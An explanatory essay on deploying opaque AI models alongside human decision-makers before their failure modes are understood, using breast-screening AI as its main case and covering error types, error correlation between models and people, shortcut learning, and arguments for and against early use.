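# Using opaque AI models alongside human decision-makers before their failure modes are understood

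## What counts as supplementary use, and what it means not to know how a model fails

Doctors, weather forecasters and welfare caseworkers increasingly consult AI models when they make decisions. Developers fit most of these models to large collections of past examples, which usually produces numerical weights that nobody can read as a chain of reasons. A human normally makes the final decision, so people who defend using these models before anyone knows how they fail argue that the model only adds to what the human would have done anyway. Whether that argument works depends on what "only adds" means and on what people don't know about the model.

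A hospital might buy a model that has done well in tests to score mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10 for signs of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study from January 2026, examined a real product of this kind. Given a randomly chosen woman with cancer and another without, the model scores the woman with cancer higher about 93 times in 100. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are discovered between screening rounds after a screening that found nothing. Some of these tumours were probably invisible or absent on the day of the scan, so not every low score was a mistake. But doctors can identify interval cancers only afterwards, so when the scan is taken, the staff know that the model is good on average but not which patients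 it will be wrong about.

### Opacity, failure modes and failure regions

A model is *opaque* when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output well enough to check an individual answer by examining the reasons for it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could trace its workings but it has too many weights to get through, or when developers retrain it before any review is finished. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. They think virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. The difference hardly matters to the radiologist on shift, who in either case cannot get a checkable explanation of why the model gave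 a scan a 3.

A human can still check an opaque system's answer against the case itself without knowing the system's reasons. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a human reviews the video and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Most of the hope for using opaque models alongside humans depends on checks like this.

A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a model goes wrong, with a cause or a recognisable set of cases that trigger it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure. The unintended ones include failures caused by using a model in conditions that differ from those in testing, and by ordinary image defects such as tilt or noise. Because the list covers models in general, the hospital can't learn from it which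 of these failure modes its own model has.

A *failure region* is a set of inputs on which the model's error rate is much higher than its average. It is useful to the hospital only if staff can tell that a patient belongs to it before they know the right answer, as they could with "scans from the old machine in the east wing". The set of every scan the model got wrong fits the definition, with an error rate of 100%, but staff can't identify its members in advance. The interval cancers have a milder version of the same problem, because they are picked out in hindsight. Some regions may have no description that a person would think to try. This is the worry behind what Rathkopf and Heinrichs, in *Trustworthy AI*, call strange error, which is an error that has a trigger people cannot see or think irrelevant, and that seems radically wrong to anyone who knows the truth.

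### Three kinds of ignorance

Not knowing how a model fails can mean not knowing how it works, how often it errs, or where it errs. Someone can know any two of these without knowing the third.

Suppose a neural network takes only the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, which gives it 1,048,576 possible inputs. Engineers who know the correct output for each input, and how often each input occurs, can test them all and get a complete list of the errors and the exact error rate without understanding any of the network's weights.

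Suppose a clinic's rule of thumb is that a heart rate above 100 is the warning sign of internal bleeding. The doctors understand the rule completely. They know it fails for patients on beta-blockers, drugs that hold the heart rate down, and suppose it fails for no one else. The doctors still don't know how often the rule fails if nobody has counted how many of the clinic's patients take beta-blockers.

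Finally, a points score that a nurse adds up by hand from age, blood pressure and three blood tests might turn out wrong for 4% of 5,000 patients. If nobody has sorted those 200 errors by kind of patient, we know how the score works and how often it fails, but not which kinds of patient it fails for. Rereading the formula won't help much, because the errors occur when patients differ from what the formula predicts, and the formula doesn't show which patients those are.

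The hospital with the mammogram model knows how often the model errs, at least for women like those in the tests. It doesn't know how the model works or which kinds of patients it gets wrong. The second gap is arguably more urgent, because a radiologist who knew which patients those were could ignore the model for them without understanding it. Learning how the model works would be useful mainly as a way to identify those patients.

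Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains why a model can have a good average score even though we don't know how it fails. Varshney uses *risk* for cases where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, so the expected harm can be calculated, and *epistemic uncertainty* for cases where they are unknown. A test score is an estimate of risk. But the training examples may not cover large parts of the range of possible inputs, because such cases are rare. In those parts, the model's output depends on its inductive bias (the assumptions in the learning method that fill gaps between examples) rather than on data. Rare cases are rare in the test set too, so they barely affect the average. Varshney argues that the maximum error matters more than the average error for a diagnostic model that a doctor will use on only a handful of patients.

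### Sensitivity and specificity

Even "how often" takes two numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives the standard definitions. *Sensitivity* is the probability that a test is positive for patients who have the condition. *Specificity* is the probability that it is negative for patients who don't. With invented counts for 10,000 women:

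| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the scan | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Model clears the scan | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. These figures are realistic. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.5% and 98.5% for radiologists working with a model in a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. A single accuracy figure would mislead, because most women are healthy. The model in the table classifies 97.8% of the women correctly, while a model that cleared everybody would classify 99% correctly and find no cancer.

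The two numbers can also hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose 25 of the 100 cancers are in women with breast implants, and the model misses 15 of those but only 5 of the other 75. Its sensitivity is then 40% for women with implants and 93% for everyone else, yet every count in the table stays the same. The US rule on software that sorts scans by urgency, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, calls for results broken down by characteristics such as disease stage and imaging equipment. These breakdowns help with failure regions that someone thought to list, but may miss others.

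### What supplementary use is

In *supplementary use*, a human makes the decision, treats the model's output as one input among others, and could decide without it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) draws a similar line to determine which software counts as a medical device. It distinguishes software that informs a clinician, who weighs its output along with everything else they know, from software meant to "replace or direct" the clinician's judgement. To avoid regulation as a device, software must also let the clinician review the basis of its recommendation, and software that analyses a medical image is a device regardless. Supplementary use is a weaker condition because it requires the human to be able to judge the case, but not the model.

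Such use takes several forms, and breast screening has tried most of them.

When the model is a **second reader**, the human reads the scan first and sees the model's marks only afterward. In one variant, the radiologists never see the model's result. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the model's score, and a score above a preset level sent the scan to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

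In what the FDA calls concurrent reading, the human can see the model's output at any time while reading the case. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews a Korean study, AI-STREAM, that gave radiologists a model's support in a programme where only one person reads each scan.

In one supplementary use, the model sorts scans by urgency, moving some up the queue. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, this type of software provides only the priority or alert from its analysis, so the radiologist must still interpret the whole scan.

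A model can be used to decide which cases a second person reviews. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish trial, scans with low or intermediate model scores went to one radiologist, and scans with high scores went to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share that went to one radiologist at about 90%. The radiologists also saw the model's marks, so the trial combined this use with another, in which people read the model's output alongside the case.

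The last form is hard to classify. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist looked at every scan and could have read it unaided, so the model supplemented that radiologist's decision. But for nine women in ten, it also replaced the second radiologist. A hospital that says its model "only supplements" should therefore specify whose decisions the model supplements.

### Hard cases

An emergency doctor is alerted that a patient is about to have a heart attack. The doctor has the authority to overrule the alert and, given an hour, the skill to do so, but has only two minutes to act. The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review the output of software for critical, time-sensitive tasks, because they are unlikely to have time. It may choose not to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure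 and a blood test, but not if the program estimates that risk for the next 24 hours. Wood and Rebera argue more generally that having a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the human can intervene, and that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading.

If the doctor acts on the alert because there is no time to weigh anything else, the model has replaced the doctor for that decision, whatever the hospital's protocol calls it. If the doctor had already examined the patient and formed a view when the alert came, the model can still be supplementary, because two minutes may be enough to compare two opinions even when it is far too little time to form one. A tight deadline is therefore more likely to turn a model into a replacement when it runs alongside the case than when it serves as a second reader.

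A human who has lost the skill to decide alone is harder to spot. A radiologist who has worked for ten years with the model's marks on every image, for example, might no longer find small tumours without them. The procedure has not changed, and the radiologist still has plenty of time, is free to disagree and signs every report. But the use was supplementary partly because the radiologist could make the decision without the model, and that is no longer true. The model has replaced the radiologist in searching for tumours, though perhaps not yet in judging the ones it marks.

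A senior colleague who can still read scans without the model seems to preserve the department's skill only if they actually read the scans in question. A hospital can test whether its staff depend on the model by switching it off on randomly chosen days and checking how many cancers they find. If managers think this test would be too dangerous, the staff probably do depend on it.

Some models sort cases so that nobody looks closely at those labeled "low risk." This goes much further than sorting by urgency, which changes only the order of the queue. Manufacturers word their claims to fit the milder use. The regulatory summary for one chest X-ray tool, which Innolitics reposts, says that the tool is not intended to rule out critical findings or to preclude clinical assessment. A separate 2022 FDA guidance document on marketing submissions for detection software uses the term "computer-triage"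 for devices that "reduce or eliminate" care that a clinician now provides, such as a program that picks out normal MRI scans so that no clinician need review them.

If no clinician reads the scans that a model labels normal, the model's label is the final decision on those scans, and the use is not supplementary. With the counts in the table, the model would supplement a human on the 278 scans it flags and replace one on the other 9,722. The same software could be supplementary in a hospital where an unhurried radiologist reads every scan by evening, but not in one where the low-risk scans get a glance at the end of a long shift. In the second hospital, a human still makes the decision on paper but mostly not in practice, and someone would have to check reading times to find that out.

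Mistakes in that pile also take the longest to discover. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Medicine* (2025) contrasts them with the failures of a well-known model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. That model missed many cases, but doctors soon noticed because hospital patients with sepsis get worse fast. When a model wrongly calls a serious condition benign and the patient goes home, the error can go unnoticed for years. The 20 women with cancer whom the model in the table cleared would be in that position, and the hospital would have no reason to suspect an error until some of them came back with symptoms.

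## How AI errors differ from human errors

Skeptics doubt that procedures for catching human mistakes will work for AI, because they think AI errors differ from human errors in kind, not just in number. If a hospital's mammogram model went wrong where a tired or inexperienced radiologist would, the staff would know which scans to double-check and could use the procedures they already have.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, 2025), by Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and Nathan Sanders, argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't err the way people do. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, will make more when tired, and will often admit to not knowing the answer. Many safeguards rely on these patterns.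 Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on the limb that a surgeon is about to operate on. In Schneier and Sanders's account, a model's errors are spread more evenly across topics, so it might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds as confident when it is absurdly wrong as when it is right.

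The essay gives examples but no measurements. Other researchers have measured several of these differences, and their results support some parts of the claim much better than others.

### Strange error

Rathkopf and Heinrichs name the two properties that make an error strange. *Subtlety* means that the error's trigger is hidden or seems irrelevant, and *radicality* means that the answer is wildly wrong.

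Strange errors differ from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has deliberately and subtly altered to make a model fail. In the best-known case, from 2014, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but an image-recognition network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. An adversarial example might only make a network confuse two breeds of terrier, which is not radical enough to count as a strange error. Strange errors can also happen without any tampering. ImageNet-A, for instance, is a collection of ordinary photographs chosen because networks get them badly wrong.

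The philosopher Paul Humphreys illustrated radicality with a man called Roger, who sorts photographs. Roger is nearly always right about which ones show cubes, so we assume he knows what a cube is. Then he calls a cube a hippopotamus. This lowers his score no more than mistaking a slightly squashed box for a cube would, but it does far more damage to our confidence in his other answers. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that models make errors like this because they don't arrange the possible answers as we do. A person who misidentifies a hippopotamus will probably say "elephant", but a network's second choice may be something that looks nothing like a hippopotamus to us.

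Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that mistakes may not be radical when the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", because there is no far-off answer to give. They expect more trouble from models that choose among hundreds of diagnoses, and imagine one that reports meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some inscrutable pattern in the data. (This is milder than Roger's mistake, since both conditions can cause headaches and seizures.) But they may underestimate the problem with yes-or-no models, because an error can also be radical when the case is easy. If a model cleared a scan with a tumour that any medical student would spot, a radiologist would probably find that about as baffling as the hippopotamus.

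As a remedy, Humphreys also suggested having experts rate how far apart the possible answers are, then relying only on models whose answers are never more than a set distance from the truth. But as Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out, testing can show only that a model hasn't made such an error yet. The rule might also exclude the more accurate of two models.

They hope that a theory of how these errors arise will eventually make them predictable, and until then they doubt that anyone is to blame for failing to foresee one. *The strangest error*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, argues that no such theory is possible. The theory would have to predict, without running the model, which accidental patterns the model had picked up. According to the post, this would require solving the problem of induction, the philosophical problem of how past cases can justify conclusions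 about new ones. This argument seems too strong, because nobody has solved the problem of induction for human error either, yet we can predict that tired drivers will miss their exits. A theory that predicted only some strange errors would still be useful.

### The oncologist and the model

Suppose an oncologist judges that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, while a model with the same data classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases, and the model in 990. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified to the extent that the process behind it is reliable. On this view, the model's answer is better justified and nothing else matters. Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who use this example, disagree because the scores show only how many errors each makes, not what kind.

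If all we know is that an oncologist is right about 95% of patients and a model is right about 99%, we should side with the model when they disagree. Suppose both judged the same 1,000 patients, so that the oncologist was wrong about 50 and the model about 10. If they were never wrong about the same patient, they disagreed about 60 patients, and the model was right about 50 of those. If the oncologist was also wrong about all 10 patients the model got wrong, they disagreed about 40, and the model was right every time. So the model was right in at least five out of six disagreements.

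Knowing which patients the errors involved could reverse this conclusion. Suppose 20 of the patients had a rare blood disorder, and all 10 of the model's errors were among them. The oncologist made only one error in this group, about a patient whom the model got right. The two disagreed about 11 of the 20, and the oncologist was right about 10 of them. If the new patient has the disorder, the hospital should side with the oncologist, even though the model's overall score is better.

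The harm from each error also matters. Perhaps most of the oncologist's 50 errors concerned borderline patients, for whom the choice made little difference. The model made a fifth as many errors, so if its average error did more than five times as much harm, it would do more harm in total. A hospital that knows nothing else can reasonably use the better score as a tiebreaker, but the score doesn't settle the case. A hospital that hasn't studied how the model fails can't tell whether this patient is one of the exceptions.

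### Measuring whether two judges fail on the same cases

*Error consistency* measures how far two judges err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two judges "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. For two judges who are each 90% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 84% of cases, κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11.

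Over 1,000 cases, each judge makes 100 errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 cases, but they are both wrong on 20. A κ of 1 would mean they shared all 100 errors, and a κ below 0 would mean they shared fewer than expected by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that κ counts two different wrong answers as agreement, such as when one respondent calls a cube a hippopotamus and another calls it a box. So κ can show whether a model fails in the same cases as people, but not whether its failures are radical.

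*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared how people and 16 image-recognition networks sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. It used κ, which measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same pictures, beyond the overlap expected by chance. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had a κ of only 0.068 with people. Networks were much more consistent with one another, and on line drawings two networks with quite different designs reached 0.793. The networks shared many errors that people mostly did not make.

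Those networks are now history. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for more recent vision models, still well short of 1, on images chosen to be unlike their training data. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify. Here are some of their results:

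| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.2% | 0.460 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |

The first row gives the average κ between two people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four matched that average. But people also vary widely: when Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. All but one of the 23 commercial models scored at least 0.313, so on this task nearly all of them resembled people in their errors about as much as the least typical person did.

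This is strong evidence against the idea that models always fail on different cases from people, but it comes from a favourable task. Geirhos and colleagues had already found the gap between models and people narrowing on silhouettes in 2020. Models that looked human-like on one of Athreya and Malladi's tasks often didn't on the others, such as picking the odd one out of three colours. A κ measured on silhouettes therefore may not carry over to mammograms.

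### Shortcut learning

Models can fail where people wouldn't because models sometimes get the right answer from cues that people ignore. In *shortcut learning*, a model learns to rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training examples but is unrelated to what people want it to detect.

The standard medical example dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams reported models that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation techniques to investigate such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They found that the models relied on confounding features rather than signs of disease, so the models looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. They attribute this to how developers had gathered the images, which made shortcuts very easy to learn.

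Suppose developers train a model to detect COVID in X-rays. All their COVID images come from one hospital and all their healthy images from another, and only the first hospital prints a small "R" in the corner of its X-rays. A model that relies only on the "R" will classify every training image correctly, so training won't push it to use features of the lungs. It will also correctly classify any of these images that the developers set aside for testing. But at a third hospital that prints an "R" on every X-ray, it will classify every patient as having COVID.

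*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists less obvious shortcuts that models have exploited, including patient positioning and text annotations, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. If the additional COVID images also come from the hospital that prints the "R", the shortcut works just as well. DeGrave and colleagues say that even testing on outside data isn't enough to rule out a shortcut.

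Shortcut errors are subtle in Rathkopf and Heinrichs' sense, since nobody reading an X-ray for pneumonia would care about a letter in the corner. But they are easy to understand once someone has found the shortcut, and some shortcuts can be found in advance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID images from the others better than chance, a diagnostic model could use the same cue. The study found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is roughly the kind of partial prediction that the HLRS post seems to rule out, although it works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for.

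Something similar may happen in language models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, took 48 multiple-choice science questions and shuffled the answer options, whose order a person would consider irrelevant. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. Both it and the larger GPT-4.1 tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content.

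### One model at many sites

When 100 hospitals install the same model, they all get the same shortcuts. Suppose each hospital sees one case a year of an unusual kind of tumour, and any given radiologist has a one-in-five chance of missing it. The radiologists will miss about 20 of these tumours a year and catch about 80, so the profession will have plenty of experience of what they look like. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the model always misses this kind of tumour, and that otherwise it always catches it. The expected number of misses is still 20, but there is now a one-in-five chance that the model will miss all 100. If that happens, no hospital will be able to compare its missed case with one the model detected.

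Hospitals have different scanners and patients, so one model's errors wouldn't repeat exactly from site to site. Using one model everywhere also has the advantage that a single correction can fix a problem at every site once someone notices it.

Evidence from language models suggests that buying from different companies would protect hospitals less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models'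 mistakes become more similar as the models improve, using a refined version of κ that distinguishes between different wrong answers.

Newer studies also suggest that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models, Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14. A few of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. It is still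 large enough that a second model's agreement should count for less than a second person's.

Errors that models share can hurt the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same job. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had picked its quarter at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models underrated would have had little chance of finding an employer that ranked them higher.

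### Systematic and run-to-run errors

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it normally chooses its words partly at random. Some of its errors are *systematic*, meaning that they recur whenever someone repeats the input. Others are *run-to-run*, meaning that they appear on only some attempts. A typical network for scoring scans has no such randomness and gives the same image the same score every time, so all its errors are systematic in this sense.

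Suppose a tumour is 20 mm wide. One model measures it as 26 mm every time, and another measures it as 14 mm half the time and 26 mm the other half. Both are always 6 mm out, so both have an average squared error of 36 mm². This error is the sum of squared bias, where bias is the difference between the average answer and the truth, and variance, which measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance, so averaging many attempts would bring the second model's answer to about 20 mm but leave the first's at 26 mm.

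Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this division to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They generally asked a model each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. In one family of models, the larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where variance's share of the error stayed constant or grew with model size. Averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias, as in the tumour example.

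*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Althoubi tested a smaller and a larger model on five sets of questions, each with and without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probability of a match rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned.

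The two findings are compatible. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared long reasoning with short. The studies also measured different things: whether a model's wrong answers match each other, and whether its answers are consistent from run to run. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of eight and gives the same wrong answer the other three times, its wrong answers match perfectly, but its answers are still inconsistent. Reasoning seems to reduce a model's errors and make the remaining ones more alike, but the same model can still be erratic on problems that need long reasoning.

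Other recent work has found plenty of systematic error. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that can read images on following paths through a picture, running each model three times. The κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, so the models mostly failed on the same pictures each time. Each answer was a sequence of eight colours, and when two runs failed on the same picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Ding analysed the work of 18 people on a graduate computing course who had written their own prompts to put GPQA questions to GPT-4.1. On 28% of the questions, for everyone who tried them, the model gave mostly the same answer on repeated attempts and was rarely right. Usually only two or three people tried a given question, and GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason before answering, so the figure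 may not apply to current models.

Neither run-to-run errors nor systematic errors dominate everywhere. Run-to-run errors are easier for a user to deal with, because asking again may expose them. A systematic error will recur however many times the question is repeated, and may look more trustworthy each time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that apply medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, even after allowing for their medical knowledge as measured by benchmarks. This correlation across models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone.

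### Objections to a difference in kind

Many model errors look fairly human. Schneier and Sanders point out that models react to small changes in a question's wording, as people do in opinion polls, and that some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Model errors also appear to cluster, though people are bad at guessing where. A given model fails on the same items run after run, and different models often fail together, so the claim by Schneier and Sanders that errors fall evenly across topics looks too strong.

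People also make bizarre errors. Qualified surgeons have operated on the wrong leg, and surgical teams have left instruments inside patients, which is why hospital staff mark limbs and count instruments. These examples come from Schneier and Sanders, but they suggest the opposite of the pair's claim that such errors are rare in people and that we tend not to let those who make them take important decisions. The mistakes are as radical as anything in ImageNet-A. They are less troubling than strange errors mainly because we understand the circumstances that produce them, such as haste, distraction and the similarity of a patient's two legs, and marking the limb deals with most of that. Subtlety therefore seems to be the more important of the two properties of strange error, since a hospital can guard against even a ridiculous mistake if it knows what triggers it.

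The silhouette results give only mixed support for the idea that AI errors become more human-like as models improve. OpenAI's models became somewhat more human-like between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus went from 0.431 to 0.589, then to 0.329 and 0.389, over four successive versions. Some of this movement is probably chance, since there were only 80 images. Still, Opus 4.7 was less human-like than Opus 4.6 despite being slightly more accurate, so a hospital that upgraded its model because of a better accuracy score could find that the new model makes mistakes on different cases.

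AI errors come with fewer warning signs than human errors. People can be confidently wrong, but their doubts are somewhat informative, and colleagues can see when someone is exhausted. A model doesn't get tired, which is an advantage, but it also means that nobody can use the time of day to guess when its answers are getting worse. Checking whether a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly is a rough substitute for expressed doubt, but its usefulness varies a lot between models. In Ding's small test on 48 GPQA questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 37% of all questions but only 20% of those where at least eight of its ten answers agreed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the error rate fell only from 42% to 36%.

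## The argument for early use, and the objections to each premise

Plenty of people accept that models fail in odd and poorly mapped ways and still think that a hospital can start using one now. Their case rests on four premises:

1. People may use a tool on evidence that it works, without knowing how it works.
2. A model's accuracy in tests is evidence that it will be right about the case at hand.
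3. A human with the final say will stop the errors that testing missed.
4. If the model contributes to harm, someone will be answerable for it.

If all four are true, the hospital doesn't have to find the model's failure modes before using it. Waiting also harms patients, because radiologists already miss cancers. Suppose 100 women with cancer come to a screening programme each year, and the radiologists find 75 of the cancers on their own but would find 80 with the model's help. Each year the hospital spends studying the model's failures before using it, five women miss an earlier diagnosis. Since nobody can show that a list of failure modes is complete, a hospital that insisted on a complete list would never start using the model.

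This is a good reason not to insist on a complete list, but a much weaker reason to skip a three-month check on the hospital's own patients, which would delay one or two diagnoses and might reveal a problem that affects far more. The five women are also hypothetical, because waiting delays diagnoses only if radiologists do better with the model than without it, and a hospital that hasn't tried the model on its own patients doesn't yet know whether they do.

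### Treatments that worked before anyone understood them

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have always relied on things they don't understand. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the same point about paracetamol in *Justifiability and AI*, and argue that people trust drugs like this mainly because they trust the trials and regulators behind them.

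London also thinks that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, and it took a series of trials to disprove it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, connects London's argument with evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks randomised trials far above expert opinion as evidence about a treatment. If a good trial has shown that a model helps patients, demanding the model's reasons as well would hold it to a standard doctors don't apply to drugs. One interviewee in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of rare-disease diagnosis, would trust an AI on the same terms as "a new cardiovascular drug" backed by a good trial.

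Human judgement is often opaque too. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) cites London's point that doctors rarely document how they form an overall impression of a patient. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, replies that we can explain human decisions by their social setting, even when we don't know what anyone was thinking. If a junior doctor orders too many scans, for example, we might ask how the hospital trained them, or what happened to the last colleague who missed something. The answers often help us predict what sort of mistake to expect, even though they won't explain why a particular radiologist misread a particular scan.

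Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor is justified in believing a model's output without understanding how the model works, if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow four signs of such a process from earlier work on computer simulations: developers have checked the system against known answers and real data, its results don't depend on quirks of how they built it, it has a record of successful use, and experts vouch for it.

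They also think looking inside the model helps less than people hope. Suppose a second program shows which features of a mole led the first program to classify it as cancerous. The doctor now needs a reason to trust the second program's explanation, and that program may be just as opaque as the first.

Grote finds Durán and Jongsma's account of reliability promising but too vague to use. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that happens to be right, so a model slightly better than a terrible predecessor might qualify. They also don't specify how accurate or robust a model has to be.

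Their conclusion is also modest because they hold that a justified belief in the output doesn't yet justify acting on it. If a model correctly reports that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks

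The comparison works well for unknown mechanisms. If a large trial showed that fewer women died of breast cancer when radiologists used a model, it would be odd to withhold the model because nobody could interpret its weights.

It works less well for predicting whether a good result in one place will hold in another. Grote observes that doctors often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary patients if the trial included the relevant groups. But a model's performance can drop at another hospital in the same city. In Thailand, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease couldn't grade many of a hospital's images because of poor lighting, although it had outperformed specialists during development. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

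Models can also go out of date. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, notes that aspirin always works in the same way, while many models change as they take in new data. Even a frozen model can become wrong as the world changes. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still treats doubtful scans from that area as serious. Some patients have operations they don't need, and the mistake is hard to see because nobody can tell which of the removed tumours would have stayed harmless.

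The largest gap may be in what people have tested. Before a hospital uses a model, London wants researchers to compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and wants regulators to limit its use to the tasks it passed. An accuracy score on stored scans is more like a promising laboratory result, and London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London's argument therefore supports using a model that nobody understands only if it has been well tested.

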